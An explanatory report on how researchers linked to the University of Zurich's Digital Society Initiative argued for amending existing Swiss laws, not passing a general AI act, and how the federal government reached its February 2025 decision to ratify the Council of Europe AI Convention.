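# The University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative and Swiss federal AI regulation

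## The Digital Society Initiative and how Switzerland makes AI law

The Digital Society Initiative (DSI) is the University of Zurich's interdisciplinary network for research on the digital transformation of society. Since 2021, some of its researchers have argued that Switzerland should regulate artificial intelligence by adapting its existing laws instead of passing one general AI act, as the European Union did. On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, the seven-member government that proposes most federal bills, chose a broadly similar course. Officials are still drafting an AI bill, and according to the Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), public comment on it will begin in spring 2027.

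The DSI's advice and federal policy can be similar without one having caused the other. Judging how much the DSI influenced the government requires knowing who belongs to the DSI and at which stages outsiders can affect Swiss lawmaking.

### A network of 1,400 researchers

Professors from all seven of the university's faculties developed the idea for the Digital Society Initiative (DSI) in 2015. They launched it in September 2016, with the President of the Swiss Confederation, Johann Schneider-Ammann, giving the opening speech, and the University Executive Board formally founded it on 17 May 2017. The DSI's *History & Impact* reports 90 members at the end of 2016. Its *DSI Roadmap 2026/27* reports that by September 2025 around 1,400 researchers from Zurich and elsewhere were taking part, more than 300 of them professors at the university. The researchers organized themselves into 14 "communities",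 which apply each year for DSI money. One has law in its name (AI and Law), and the others range from gaming and libraries to health and sustainability.

A steering committee of the university's management and the deans elects the DSI's Board of Directors and approves its budget, and the board divides the money among the communities. The university contributes funding, and the UZH Foundation seeks private donors. The DIZH, a joint digitalization program of four Zurich institutions, also pays for DSI postdocs and shared research infrastructure. The Zurich University of the Arts puts that program at CHF 300 million for 2020 to 2029, including CHF 108.3 million in special funding from the canton. Those sums cover all four institutions, so they give little indication of the DSI's own budget. The DSI's future after 2029 is undecided, and the DSI does not have the authority to decide it.

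The Digital Society Initiative (DSI) has counted support for policy-making among its tasks from early on, and its roadmap lists politics, public administration and NGOs first among the audiences it wants to reach. In 2021 it set up what it called its own think tank, the Strategy Lab. Each year the board picks a topic, and a group of researchers from different fields works on it, usually in retreats and workshops, and publishes the result, typically as a position paper. The first lab, in 2021, dealt with the legal framework for AI as a whole, two years before the federal government ordered its own review. Later labs covered AI in medicine, AI in education and research, disinformation, quantum technology and, in 2026, interdisciplinary research.

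### Who speaks when "the DSI" speaks

Four people come up again and again in this story, and only two of them hold their main office at the DSI today.

Abraham Bernstein, a computer scientist with a doctorate from MIT, led the Board of Directors at the launch in 2016 and still appears as a director. Markus Christen trained in neuroinformatics, qualified as a lecturer in biomedical ethics in 2015, and has been the DSI's managing director since the launch. (English-language university pages give both men the title "managing director", which causes some confusion. UZH News, reporting on the launch, had Bernstein leading the board and Christen as managing director.)

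Florent Thouvenin, a full professor of information and communications law, is the lawyer of the group. The University of Zurich's notice *Ernennung Prof. Dr. Florent Thouvenin zum Direktor und Fellow* confirms him as a DSI director and names him a fellow for the spring semester of 2018. He was still a director when his AI law project began in 2021. The Digital Society Initiative's *Board of Directors* no longer lists him, and Sarah Summers now represents the law faculty.

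Thouvenin is based at a different body, the Center for Information Technology, Society, and Law (ITSL), which is led by the Faculty of Law and dates from 2015, before the DSI. Stephanie Volz, a media and data protection lawyer and practising attorney, became its scientific managing director in 2021. The University of Zurich describes the ITSL as a contact point for the whole of Switzerland that writes expert opinions for administrative bodies and associations, on matters such as network blocking and cloud services. The ITSL is one of the DSI's 12 partners, and the two share people. Thouvenin chairs the ITSL's executive board, and Bernstein is a member.

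The 2021 position paper on a legal framework for AI is hard to attribute to the DSI alone. It is a DSI document, since it came out of the first Strategy Lab, under a scientific committee of five that included Bernstein, Thouvenin and Christen. But the DSI's *First DSI Strategy Lab* describes the ITSL as "closely involved", and the ITSL displays the paper on its home page.

The ITSL also ran its own research project from July 2021 to June 2024, with money from the Mercator Foundation Switzerland. Thouvenin, Volz, the Basel law professor Nadja Braun Binder and her assistant Liliane Obrecht set out to draft legal provisions, some for AI use in general and some for public administration and the media, and to present them in white papers on subjects such as discrimination, manipulation and transparency. *Comprehensible Algorithms*, the project description from the Center for Information Technology,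 Society, and Law, includes measures to help the new provisions enter the legislative process. This is good evidence that the project was intended to influence legislation, but it doesn't show whether anyone in Bern took the provisions up. Calling the work "the DSI's" would also overlook the contributions of a Basel professor and a private foundation.

Professors also publish and talk to journalists in their own names. A "University of Zurich" or "DSI" affiliation under a byline identifies the author but doesn't commit anyone else to the author's views, including the 1,400 researchers, most of whom had no part in writing a position on AI law.

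Careless attribution can turn one lawyer's opinion into the view of a whole university network. It can also make a single source look like several. If Thouvenin contributed to a DSI position paper, an ITSL white paper and a newspaper article that all recommend the same thing, a reader could mistake his view for three independent endorsements. The DSI's own review of its impact does little to clarify its influence on legislation. It gathered data for its tenth anniversary, using indicators that include citations and joint publications across faculties. The DSI's *Sixth DSI Strategy Lab* concentrated on research, teaching and university structures, and effects on legislation were not among its main subjects.

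### From a mandate to a possible referendum

Most of the work on a Swiss federal law happens before Parliament sees a text.

Lawmaking starts with a mandate: parliament can adopt a motion obliging the Federal Council to act, or the Federal Council can instruct its own officials. For AI, the Federal Council instructed its officials on 22 November 2023 to review the regulatory options. This review is called the AI overview (*Auslegeordnung* in German).

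The administration then reports back with an overview based on three studies: a legal analysis, a survey of existing and planned rules by sector, and a comparison of 20 countries. The Federal Office of Justice (FOJ, Bundesamt für Justiz) wrote the legal analysis, a 184-page report published in German as *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024). A report like this determines which options ministers are given and how those options are described, but it doesn't change the law.

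The Federal Council then makes a decision in principle, in which it picks a direction and tells its departments what to draft. It did this for AI in February 2025, when it also decided to ratify the AI Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Such a decision guides the administration but does not bind Parliament.

As of December 2026, Switzerland's binding AI rules are at the drafting stage. The FOJ is writing them with the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) and the foreign ministry, while OFCOM coordinates the non-binding measures, such as industry standards and voluntary commitments. The Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* also lists among the offices involved the data protection commissioner, who monitors compliance with the Data Protection Act, and the intellectual property institute, which looks at copyright and patents.

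When the draft is ready, the Federal Council opens the consultation (*Vernehmlassung*). Cantons, parties, associations and anyone else may comment, usually for at least three months. Officials evaluate the replies and rework the text, sometimes heavily. The Federal Council then adopts a bill and sends it to Parliament with a detailed explanation called the dispatch.

In Parliament a committee of each chamber examines the bill before the full chamber debates it. The National Council and the Council of States have equal powers, so both must pass the same wording. Opponents then have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures against a new federal act, and if they succeed the voters decide by simple majority. Opponents can also force a referendum on Parliament's approval of a treaty that requires new legislation. The threat of a referendum affects the whole procedure, because it gives officials and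 ministers good reason to find out early who might collect signatures and to accommodate them.

### Where academics get in

Researchers can enter at nearly every stage, though some doors are much easier to document than others.

The ITSL's project planned workshops with authorities, companies, AI developers and civil society from the start, on the reasoning that only solutions worked out with those affected stand a chance in Parliament. The DSI also teaches legislators directly. With Parldigi, a group of members of Parliament interested in digital policy, it held its first Digital MasterClass in the Federal Parliament in 2021, and it plans to continue the courses through 2028. Members who attend may recall an argument from a course when they consider a bill years later, without remembering where they heard it.

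Commissioned studies are more tangible. An office that lacks expertise or wants outside backing can order a report, which then carries the office's name. The Center for Information Technology, Society, and Law has done commissioned work for OFCOM on the governance of disinformation. Once a draft is public, a professor or an institute can submit a consultation response like anyone else. Parliamentary committees can invite experts to hearings. Researchers can also use the press at any stage. Those at the DSI write, give interviews, and run workshops that train journalists on digital topics.

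Some of these routes are better documented than others. The government publishes consultation responses, so a reader can compare a professor's proposal with the later bill. Committee deliberations are generally confidential, and an informal conversation at a workshop leaves no record. The written record will therefore tend to understate informal influence, but its gaps also make it easy to claim influence that nobody can check. Timing also matters, because an idea that reaches officials before the decision in principle can affect the direction of a law, whereas people responding to a consultation are mostly arguing over a direction the government has already taken.

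### One AI act or many amendments

The researchers and the government were arguing about which of two legal designs to choose. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets duties according to the risk of a system's use. Woll calls this approach risk-based regulation in *Das Rahmenübereinkommen des Europarats über KI und Menschenrechte, Demokratie und Rechtsstaatlichkeit*. A lawyer applying the Act asks whether something is an AI system and, if so, which risk category its use falls into. The alternative is to start with a country's existing laws, such as those on data protection, employment or medical devices, and amend them where AI has opened a gap.

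The terms "sector-specific" and "technology-neutral", which people often use interchangeably for that second route, mean different things. A sector-specific rule applies to one field, such as road traffic or banking, and may mention AI by name. A technology-neutral rule addresses an effect, such as discrimination, whatever technology causes it, and can cover the entire economy, as the Data Protection Act does for personal data. The Federal Council's plan combines the two. According to the Federal Office of Communications, amendments should be as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection.

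Suppose a woman applies online for a consumer loan, and the bank's software turns her down within seconds.

The EU AI Act classifies the use of AI to assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Once the duties for such systems apply, the company that built the software must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and make human oversight possible before putting it on the market. A bank that uses such a system must tell loan applicants so and, if they ask, explain its role in the decision. Authorities can act against a defective system even if no applicant complains.

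Swiss law starts from the decision. The Data Protection Act already requires a bank to inform a loan applicant when software alone has made a decision that affects her significantly. She can then state her case and ask for a person to review it. But if the software gives lower scores to people with foreign-sounding names, the legislature would have to add a rule, because Switzerland has no general statute against discrimination by private companies. It could forbid lenders and other businesses to disadvantage people because of their origin. This rule would be technology-neutral, covering decisions made by loan officers as well as by software. Or the legislature could add a sector rule to consumer credit law that requires lenders to test their scoring software for bias.

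Each design has an obvious weakness. A general act has to define AI, and any definition will cover some harmless programs and miss some harmful ones. It would also miss a clerk with a crude checklist, who can discriminate as effectively as a neural network. A ban on discriminatory outcomes avoids that problem but usually depends on somebody noticing the harm. The rejected applicant sees only her own refusal, and she would need the bank's data on everybody else to find out that the software treats people like her worse.

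## The 2021 position paper and the work that led to it

DSI researchers advised against a Swiss "AI law" in an April 2020 study for the foundation TA-SWISS, a year before the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act. TA-SWISS has a mandate from Parliament and the Federal Council to examine the opportunities and risks of new technologies, Bellucci writes in *20 Jahre TA-SWISS*. Markus Christen led the study with Clemens Mader of the materials research institute Empa and Johann Čas of the Austrian Academy of Sciences. Bernstein, Thouvenin and Braun Binder were among the 18 authors.

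Christen, Mader and colleagues (2020), in *Wenn Algorithmen für uns entscheiden*, combined a literature review with workshops and a two-stage survey of more than 300 experts. They looked at AI in work, education and research, consumption, media and public administration, and left out speculation about superintelligent systems. Their first general recommendation was that lawmakers regularly look for concrete problems in each field and solve them with technology-neutral rules, while following developments in the EU. They wanted stricter standards for the state than for companies. They also wanted companies to give civil society organizations, on request, enough information to spot harmful developments. They considered a general requirement of market approval for AI excessive.

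*Kopflos klug*, TA-SWISS's short version of the study, rejects an AI law because people use AI for such different tasks, each with its own legal questions, that one uniform set of rules would not fit. It lists an OFCOM official and two officials from the State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation in the group that accompanied the study, so at least three federal officials knew the argument in 2020.

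The EU proposal came on 21 April 2021, and two months later six law professors published a response to it. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Braun Binder, Burri and colleagues (2021) complained that Switzerland had been largely passive on AI, although it had legislated surprisingly fast on blockchain. A federal working group had concluded in 2019 that there was essentially no need for new rules. The professors also rejected an AI law, but they wanted more regulation than the working group did.

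### Three days in Balsthal

From 26 to 28 August 2021, a larger group met in Balsthal, in the canton of Solothurn, with funding from the DSI's Strategy Lab. Sixteen people signed the resulting paper, the Digital Society Initiative's *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Four of them had worked on the TA-SWISS study and four had written the June article; Thouvenin and Braun Binder had done both. The lawyers came from Zurich, Basel and St. Gallen. Two signatories, Anna Mätzener and Matthias Spielkamp, represented AlgorithmWatch Switzerland, which campaigns for rules on automated decision-making.

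Three federal officials also took part in the workshop: Monique Cossali Sauvain of the FOJ, Roger Dubach of the foreign ministry and Thomas Schneider of OFCOM. They represented Switzerland on the Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which was studying whether a treaty on AI was feasible. The paper lists them separately from its authors and does not record what they said. Their presence shows that the researchers had direct contact with the three offices now writing the AI bill. It doesn't show who persuaded whom, since ideas could have passed in either direction.

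### Why "algorithmic systems", and why no AI law

Although the paper's title includes "artificial intelligence", the authors mostly avoid the term, which they think "evokes misleading associations and diffuse fears". They write "algorithmic systems" instead, meaning technology in use among people, because the law applies only once a system affects somebody. The term also covers programs that work differently from AI but have the same effects, such as a lender's simple points formula.

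They argue against an AI law because the problems are not unique to AI. People also discriminate and manipulate without computers, so an AI law would miss much of the harm, and software often just makes the problem easier to see. Existing law can already deal with many of the problems, though courts and authorities may have to interpret it in new ways. The authors therefore prefer to amend selected laws, using some general rules and some for particular sectors.

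The position paper calls for general rules that are technology-neutral without exception, arguing that a rule tied to one technology will not outlive it. It accepts technology-specific rules for sectors such as medical devices and vehicles. Braun Binder and colleagues had expected less of neutrality. They called it an illusion that neutral wording shields a rule from technical change, since the rule may start to have unintended effects. In their view, neutral wording only ensures that the rule still applies.

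### What people should be able to find out

The first proposal is a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine rather than a human being. The authors suggest putting this labelling duty in the Data Protection Act, because such exchanges nearly always involve personal data. Otherwise, they think data protection law needs little change to deal with AI.

People should also be able to understand automated decisions that significantly affect them. They need to be told in plain language which data and criteria the system used, with enough information to challenge the result, but they don't need to know how the system works technically. How much explanation is enough depends on the person and on what is at stake. In a medical example from Braun Binder and colleagues, a doctor must be able to judge how reliable an AI system's reading of a scan is, while the patient usually needs to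 know only that AI contributed to the diagnosis.

The position paper suggests a public register of the algorithmic systems that the administration uses. For each system, the register would list the type and origin of the data, the legal basis, the purpose, the responsible body, the system's logic and everyone who helped to develop it. The paper doesn't ask companies for anything comparable. It also omits the TA-SWISS recommendation that civil society organizations should be able to request information from companies, which is surprising because two of its authors are from AlgorithmWatch.

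### An equal-treatment law and a shifted burden of proof

The position paper's most far-reaching proposal is a general, technology-neutral equal-treatment law, intended to close the gap in Swiss law on discrimination by private companies. It would bind lenders, employers and other businesses, and list protected characteristics such as origin, gender, age, language and disability.

The authors add a rule on evidence because a ban is of little use to people who can't prove that anyone broke it. Suppose a 56-year-old accountant applies for a job through an online portal, where a program ranks the applications. She is rejected within minutes and suspects that the program marks down older people.

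Under an ordinary burden of proof, she would have to prove that she was denied the interview because of her age. The employer or the software company holds the ranking criteria, the training data and the other applicants' scores, so she would probably lose even with a ban on age discrimination in force.

Under the proposal, the applicant would only have to make discrimination credible. She might show that she met every requirement in the advertisement and that a younger colleague with less experience got an interview. The employer would then have to prove that the decision did not rest on her age, and if it couldn't, she would win. The paper calls this reversing the burden of proof, which slightly overstates it, because the applicant must still make her claim credible (*glaubhaft machen* in the German version, the Digital Society Initiative's *Ein Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz*,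 2021). The right to an understandable decision would help her do so, because she would learn which data and criteria the program had used.

The authors think software could even make such cases easier, since a company can generally identify the criteria a program applied, while nobody can identify a manager's private thoughts. This is plausible for a points formula but much less so for a neural network. The accountant's case also becomes harder if the program never sees her age but gives lower scores to people who graduated before 1995, because the employer could truthfully show that age was not an input. The authors acknowledge that systems can use protected characteristics indirectly, but they don't explain what a company would then have to prove.

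Braun Binder and colleagues had been more pessimistic in June, writing that AI increases the danger of indirect discrimination and makes it harder to prove. Shifting the burden of proof would at least make companies bear the consequences of choosing programs they can't explain, which would give employers a reason to buy ones they can.

### Manipulation, liability and safety

The authors distinguish between the manipulation of citizens and of consumers. For citizens, they put freedom of expression first. They think platforms should disclose their criteria for showing, suppressing or flagging content and let users see how content is tailored to them, but that the state should not judge the statements themselves. For consumers, the law on unfair competition already covers false and misleading claims. The authors are less sure about endless feeds and want lawmakers to examine whether minors in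 particular need protection.

They also suggest that the law could sometimes let people undo the results of manipulation without having to define it. Swiss consumers can already withdraw from doorstep and telephone sales, and citizens can challenge a vote if false information significantly influenced it. A right of withdrawal would help someone who bought a sofa under a program's influence, but it wouldn't give a teenager back four hours spent on a video feed.

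On liability, the authors start from the problem that victims often can't prove that a system's operator was at fault. Strict liability, which requires no fault, already applies to vehicles and drones. The authors reject it as a general rule for operators of algorithmic systems but would examine it sector by sector. They expect manufacturers to become more important. The Product Liability Act fits physical goods that manufacturers can no longer influence after the sale, and the authors want it to recognize algorithmic systems as products. Manufacturers would then be responsible for a system's safe further development, unless someone else had improperly interfered with it.

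On safety, the 2021 position paper calls for protection against newer kinds of attack, such as tampering with training data, and for stricter requirements for a system that controls the power supply than for one that steers a vacuum cleaner. It leaves open whether this requires a general IT security law or whether the state could make industry standards binding.

A learning system can also change after an authority has approved it, so the position paper proposes repeating the review at each appropriate stage of development. It also suggests considering new approval procedures for care robots, toys and predictive policing tools, and certification for less risky products.

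Finally, they ask lawmakers to examine a ban or moratorium on two uses: facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public spaces where it could lead to mass surveillance, and social scoring that controls access to basics such as credit or social security. A moratorium would allow time to study the long-term effects. The co-authors did not all describe this passage the same way. AlgorithmWatch Switzerland wrote in its own announcement, *Position Paper*, that there seems to be "no alternative" to bans or moratoria for some uses, which is considerably firmer than a request to examine them.

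These last proposals make the contrast with the EU less clear, because stricter duties for dangerous uses, approval for risky products and possible bans for the highest risks look a lot like regulation by risk. The paper's approach differs from the EU proposal mainly in spreading such rules over many laws, and in relying on a ban on discrimination where the EU proposal required companies to manage risks in advance.

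### Leaving room to differ from the EU

The authors expected Swiss companies that sell in the EU to follow EU law whatever Switzerland did. They saw no reason to impose the same requirements on companies that sell only in Switzerland or don't export yet. They thought a general ban on discrimination could replace detailed rules on risk management and data quality for those companies. They wanted Switzerland to decide point by point what to adopt from EU law, to use the freedom that a Council of Europe treaty would probably leave it, and to promote its own approach abroad with like-minded countries.

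This would save a lot of paperwork for small Swiss firms that don't export. But Braun Binder and colleagues saw a risk that Swiss products would lose access to the European market if Swiss rules differed too much from the EU's.

The authors called for a broad, interdisciplinary commission of experts to work out the details. It should start promptly, while research continued on poorly understood subjects such as manipulation. The June article had made the same demand because separate offices amending separate laws without coordination could produce overlapping or contradictory rules. The Digital Society Initiative had also wanted its first Strategy Lab to produce a plan for research into concrete legal provisions, and the Comprehensible Algorithms project took on much of that work.

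### Does technology neutrality cover what is new?

Rules that don't depend on a list of techniques still cover new technology when the harm is an old one. A ban on age discrimination would apply, without rewording, to a chatbot that screens CVs, although nobody in Balsthal was writing about such chatbots. Rules that depend on a list of techniques, like the one in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, can go out of date more easily.

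But the position paper also says that algorithmic systems give some problems a new quality, because they can influence people more precisely and in far greater numbers. Its proposals address these problems less fully. A flawed ranking program may harm job applicants at every firm that buys it, rather than at a single firm as a prejudiced personnel manager does. The proposals would give each rejected applicant a better chance in court, but they include neither a supervisory authority that could inspect the program nor a right for associations to sue on behalf of everyone affected.

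Some of their own proposals are not neutral either. Their equal-treatment law avoids the problem of defining AI, but a labelling duty and a public register apply only to machines, so somebody has to decide which programs they cover. "Algorithmic system" is broader than "AI", and without a legal definition it might include a spreadsheet.

They finished a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and mostly had in mind systems that sort, score, recommend or steer. Their labelling duty would require a chatbot to identify itself, but it would not clearly cover a machine-written article or a fake video that a person posts. They don't discuss copyright in training data, although the TA-SWISS study covered intellectual property at length. They also don't consider general-use models that one company builds and thousands of others adapt, which make it harder to say who the manufacturer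 is. Some of these omissions are understandable in a six-page paper from 2021.

Their confidence in data protection law looks less justified now that companies train models on huge collections of text that include personal information. Thouvenin returned to the subject in *Ein Rechtsrahmen für KI in der Schweiz*, written after the government's decision of February 2025, and asked where the law needed to change. The preference for technology-neutral rules did not change after ChatGPT's release. Braun Binder and Thouvenin (2024) still recommended such rules in October 2024, in *Ein Rechtsrahmen für den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Schweiz*.

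### The presentation of 10 November 2021

The DSI presented the paper in Zurich with the ITSL and the University of Basel. About 80 people attended in person and another 50 online, according to the Digital Society Initiative's *Broad interest in the regulation of AI*. The most detailed account is *Rechtliche Rahmenbedingungen für Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schweiz* by Graf and Obrecht (2021). They disclose that both worked on the Comprehensible Algorithms project and that Obrecht co-wrote the position paper. They write that it was meant to start a political debate and move the legislature to act.

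Two of the officials from Balsthal gave talks. Schneider reported on the Council of Europe's work and expected negotiations on a binding treaty to begin in mid-2022. Dubach contrasted international calls for comprehensive new rules with the Swiss preference for reinterpreting existing law, correcting individual acts and adding specific provisions. This is very close to the approach in the position paper, but Dubach described it as the Swiss approach and didn't credit the paper.

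The sharpest challenge came from Bettina Berendt, a computer scientist at TU Berlin and KU Leuven, who pointed out that a company can document everything, keep its systems secure, put humans in charge and still discriminate, openly and in ways people can understand. Her objection applies to the paper's disclosure proposals if they stand alone, and it strengthens the case for the equal-treatment law.

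On the panel, Daniel Schönberger of Google said that the company was concentrating more on the EU's draft than on possible Swiss legislation, as the authors would have expected of a large exporter. He favoured rules for individual sectors. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch Switzerland wanted to close gaps in existing law and opposed sorting systems into risk categories in advance, because the risk depends on where they are used. Diego Kuonen of the federal government's AI competence network doubted that self-regulation would be any quicker than legislation.

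Graf and Obrecht report no one defending a general AI act, but the panel's makeup makes this weak evidence of a wider consensus. Müller's organization had helped write the paper, and the author's note in Müller (2022) also lists DSI membership. Another panellist, Torben Stephan, worked for the Mercator Foundation, which was funding the research project.

Schneider asked whether the long process of revising Swiss laws suited new technology. A country that amends many laws instead of passing one might have to go through that process many times. But Switzerland had just avoided this for blockchain by adapting its existing laws through a single amending act in 2020.

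## From the 2023 mandate to the February 2025 decision

In 2019 a federal working group had found existing law essentially sufficient for AI. On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council asked its officials to look at the question again. By then ChatGPT had brought AI into public debate, the EU was close to agreement on its AI Act, and the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty. Pressure also came from Parliament, where Marcel Dobler had submitted a postulate (a request for a report) asking the government to clear up legal uncertainties about AI.

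According to the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), the Federal Council gave the mandate to the department responsible for communications, where OFCOM did the work, and the foreign ministry, with a deadline of the end of 2024. The Federal Council wanted an open-ended review that started from existing Swiss law and looked for approaches compatible with both the EU AI Act and the AI Convention. It also asked about planned rules in each sector, technical standards, costs and new institutions, with particular attention to fundamental rights. Starting from existing law arguably favoured amendments over a new act, even though the review was open-ended.

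The result was the AI overview, *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), from OFCOM (BAKOM in German). About 25 federal offices contributed. The core team came from the three offices whose officials had gone to Balsthal in 2021: OFCOM, the FOJ and the foreign ministry. Outsiders could present their positions during 2024 at meetings of the Plateforme Tripartite, a forum open to anyone interested. On 11 September 2024 Federal Councillor Albert Rösti also discussed the options with invited experts from business, research and civil society. The officials' records of these meetings don't name the experts, so the overview doesn't show whether anyone from the DSI attended.

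### A treaty negotiated under a Swiss chair

Thomas Schneider, OFCOM's representative at Balsthal, chaired the negotiations on the AI Convention. Fifty-seven states took part, including all the G7 countries. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024. A chair can steer the discussion and propose compromises, but the other governments have to accept the wording.

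The negotiators disagreed over whether the treaty should bind private companies as firmly as public authorities. Article 3 settled this by requiring states to apply the treaty's obligations to their own authorities and to companies acting on an authority's behalf. States must also address the risks from other companies in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Each state declares how it will do so, either by applying the same obligations to these companies or by taking other suitable measures.

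If a public job centre uses software to decide on benefits, the Convention's obligations apply, even if a contractor runs it. If a private recruitment firm uses similar software to rank applicants, the state must address the risks but can largely choose how.

The FOJ thought that self-regulation by companies would probably not be enough to meet this duty. It also read the duty narrowly, as covering only cases in which fundamental rights have an effect between private parties. This effect can be direct, as when a woman relies on the constitutional right to equal pay against a private employer. More often it is indirect, meaning that the right applies between private parties only through an ordinary law. Because Switzerland has no general ban on private discrimination, it could do little and still meet the duty under this reading.

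The Convention exempts national defence and most research, and lets states decide whether to apply it to national security. It requires states to examine whether they need bans or moratoria on any uses of AI, but bans none itself. The 2021 position paper had recommended that Swiss lawmakers do the same for mass facial recognition and social scoring.

Civil society organizations complained in the magazine *Republik* that the negotiators had weakened the treaty under pressure from the United States, and that Switzerland had helped. The complaint reached Parliament in March 2025 through an interpellation, a set of formal questions to the government. *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*, on datenrecht.ch, reproduces the questions and the reply. The Federal Council answered on 14 May 2025 that the wording of Article 3 took account of different legal systems, particularly outside Europe, so that more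 countries could ratify the treaty. It added that such differences mattered for Switzerland too.

This answer doesn't mention the United States or really refute the complaint. It confirms that negotiators chose flexible wording on companies to keep the support of non-European countries, and that the wording also suited Switzerland. Whether that was a sensible concession for a wider treaty depends partly on how many of those countries ratify it.

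### What the officials found

The FOJ assessed Swiss law against the Convention, partly to avoid repeating the 2019 review. It found that Switzerland already did enough to protect democratic processes and to consult the public, but that its rules on transparency, legal remedies and procedural safeguards didn't go far enough. It also found that Switzerland largely lacked a general framework for assessing the risks and effects of AI systems, and effective supervision of whether the state and companies met the treaty's obligations.

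The Bundesamt für Justiz also looked at several fields that the Convention doesn't cover in detail. It concluded that existing rules could resolve most questions in these fields, though it had not examined all of federal law. Courts could adapt civil liability law to new technology because its wording is open, but the Product Liability Act needed modernizing. Lawyers still disagreed about whether training an AI system on protected works affects copyright. Criminal law could deal with someone who deliberately used AI to commit an offence, but investigators might struggle to find a culprit abroad or to work out why an opaque system had failed.

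OFCOM surveyed 66 federal offices in spring 2024 about existing and planned rules in their fields, and 41 replied. The federal police, for example, were buying a new fingerprint system and had written requirements for responsible AI use into the contract. In its report, OFCOM found that offices in different fields faced similar problems, mainly with transparency, data protection and discrimination.

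Most of the offices that replied thought sector rules alone would not be enough, and 80% were at least open to a cross-sector approach. Their officials, who would have to write the rules, feared that separate rules would contradict each other and that some sectors would get theirs much later than others. They also thought a joint approach would make better use of scarce expertise.

The third study, BAKOM's *Analyse der Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz in verschiedenen Ländern und Weltregionen* (2024), covered 20 countries and found no clearly dominant model. Britain and Israel preferred sector-specific rules, while Canada, Brazil and South Korea were working on general ones, as the EU had done. Japan and Singapore relied on voluntary guidelines for companies.

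There was little economic evidence. OFCOM sent companies a questionnaire about the effects of the EU AI Act but got very few answers, and there were no reliable figures on the size of the Swiss AI market. In meetings, most business representatives criticized copying the Act in full and preferred selective amendments to existing laws, which the DSI's researchers also recommended.

### Three options

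The officials gave the Federal Council three options, each going further than the one before.

Switzerland could carry on as before, with each office amending the laws in its own field. It would not ratify the Convention, and nobody would coordinate the response to shared problems. This option would leave companies the most freedom, but the officials expected contradictions and gaps, and doubted that it would protect fundamental rights in time.

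It could ratify the Convention and make the necessary changes to Swiss law. The officials sketched a minimal and a more ambitious version of this option. In the minimal version, public authorities would have to list their AI systems in a public register, and only some companies would have to assess the risks of their systems. Supervisors could investigate but not impose penalties. The ambitious version could extend the register to companies, strengthen protection against discrimination by private parties and let supervisors penalize violations.

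Or it could ratify the Convention and also regulate AI products along the lines of the EU AI Act. The main attraction was easier access to the EU market. For example, under an agreement between Switzerland and the EU, a Swiss testing body can approve a Swiss firm's lifts for both markets. If the lifts had an AI safety component, the EU AI Act would require an additional assessment by a body in the EU, from August 2027 under the timetable at the time. This problem affects 12 of the 20 product groups that the agreement covers, including lifts.

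But copying the Act would spare the firm the second assessment only if the EU also agreed to extend the agreement to AI, which the officials thought possible in 2028 at the earliest. Until then, firms selling only in Switzerland would bear the cost of EU-style rules while exporters gained little. This is a strong argument against early adoption, although it would be much weaker if the EU offered to extend the agreement.

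### The decision of 12 February 2025

The Federal Council chose to ratify the Convention without copying the EU AI Act. In *AI regulation* (2025), it announced that Switzerland would amend its laws as necessary and continue work on rules for sectors such as healthcare and transport. According to the Federal Office of Communications, general rules would be limited to areas central to fundamental rights, and non-binding measures would supplement the law.

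The decision allowed for common rules, as some offices had wanted, but only as an exception. It also fell between the officials' two versions of ratification. In its reply to the interpellation, the Federal Council said that the new rules would mainly affect the state, and would cover companies where fundamental rights made this necessary. This is closer to the minimal version, but it leaves the people drafting the bill to decide which companies are covered.

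The law firm Homburger, in *Swiss AI Regulation*, summarized the decision as tailored amendments and no Swiss equivalent of the EU AI Act. This is right about EU-style product regulation, but the decision doesn't rule out a new AI statute, since the overview had left the choice between amending existing acts and writing a new one as a technical question for later. According to the Federal Chancellery, the justice department was to prepare a bill for consultation by the end of 2026. The government has since moved that deadline to spring 2027.

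Rösti signed the Convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025, as BFH's *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* reports. By mid-May the EU and 13 other states, including Canada and Japan, had also signed. By signing, Switzerland expressed its intention to join, but the treaty will bind the country only after ratification.

### What the researchers were doing

Before and during the officials' work on the overview, researchers in the Comprehensible Algorithms project were developing the broad proposals of 2021 in more detail. They presented preliminary findings on transparency, discrimination and manipulation at a public event on 8 November 2022. The project produced seven white papers, listed in ITSL's *Publications*, on copyright, discrimination, manipulation, data protection, transparency in general, a public register of AI systems, and the reasons that authorities give for their decisions. The topics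 had changed somewhat since 2021, when the position paper left out copyright.

One of the white papers, *Transparenz* by Thouvenin and Volz (2024), is dated July, a month after the project ended. The FOJ stopped considering new developments on 31 August, so its lawyers would have had only a few weeks to consider the paper, unless they had seen a draft. The Federal Council had more time because it made its decision the following February.

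The team held its closing event in Bern on 19 September 2024. In their slides, Braun Binder, Thouvenin and Volz recommended technology-neutral rules aimed at concrete harms, with a combination of general and sector-specific provisions. They presented the 2021 position paper, their white papers and the government's unfinished overview as steps in the same development, though the slides don't show whether officials shared this view. Thouvenin and Volz also published a 26-page article under the same title as the event in the 2024 volume of the *Zeitschrift des Bernischen Juristenvereins*, a Bernese law journal.

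Braun Binder spoke in Bern again on 3 December 2024, ten weeks before the decision, at an event in the series "Science et Politique à table". The programme in *KI regulieren?* (Cudré-Mauroux, Braun Binder and Burri, 2024) lists talks by Braun Binder on what the EU AI Act meant for Switzerland and by Thomas Burri of the University of St. Gallen on how to use AI's opportunities in a controlled way. Both had co-written the June 2021 article, but neither represented the University of Zurich at the event, and the third speaker came from Fribourg.

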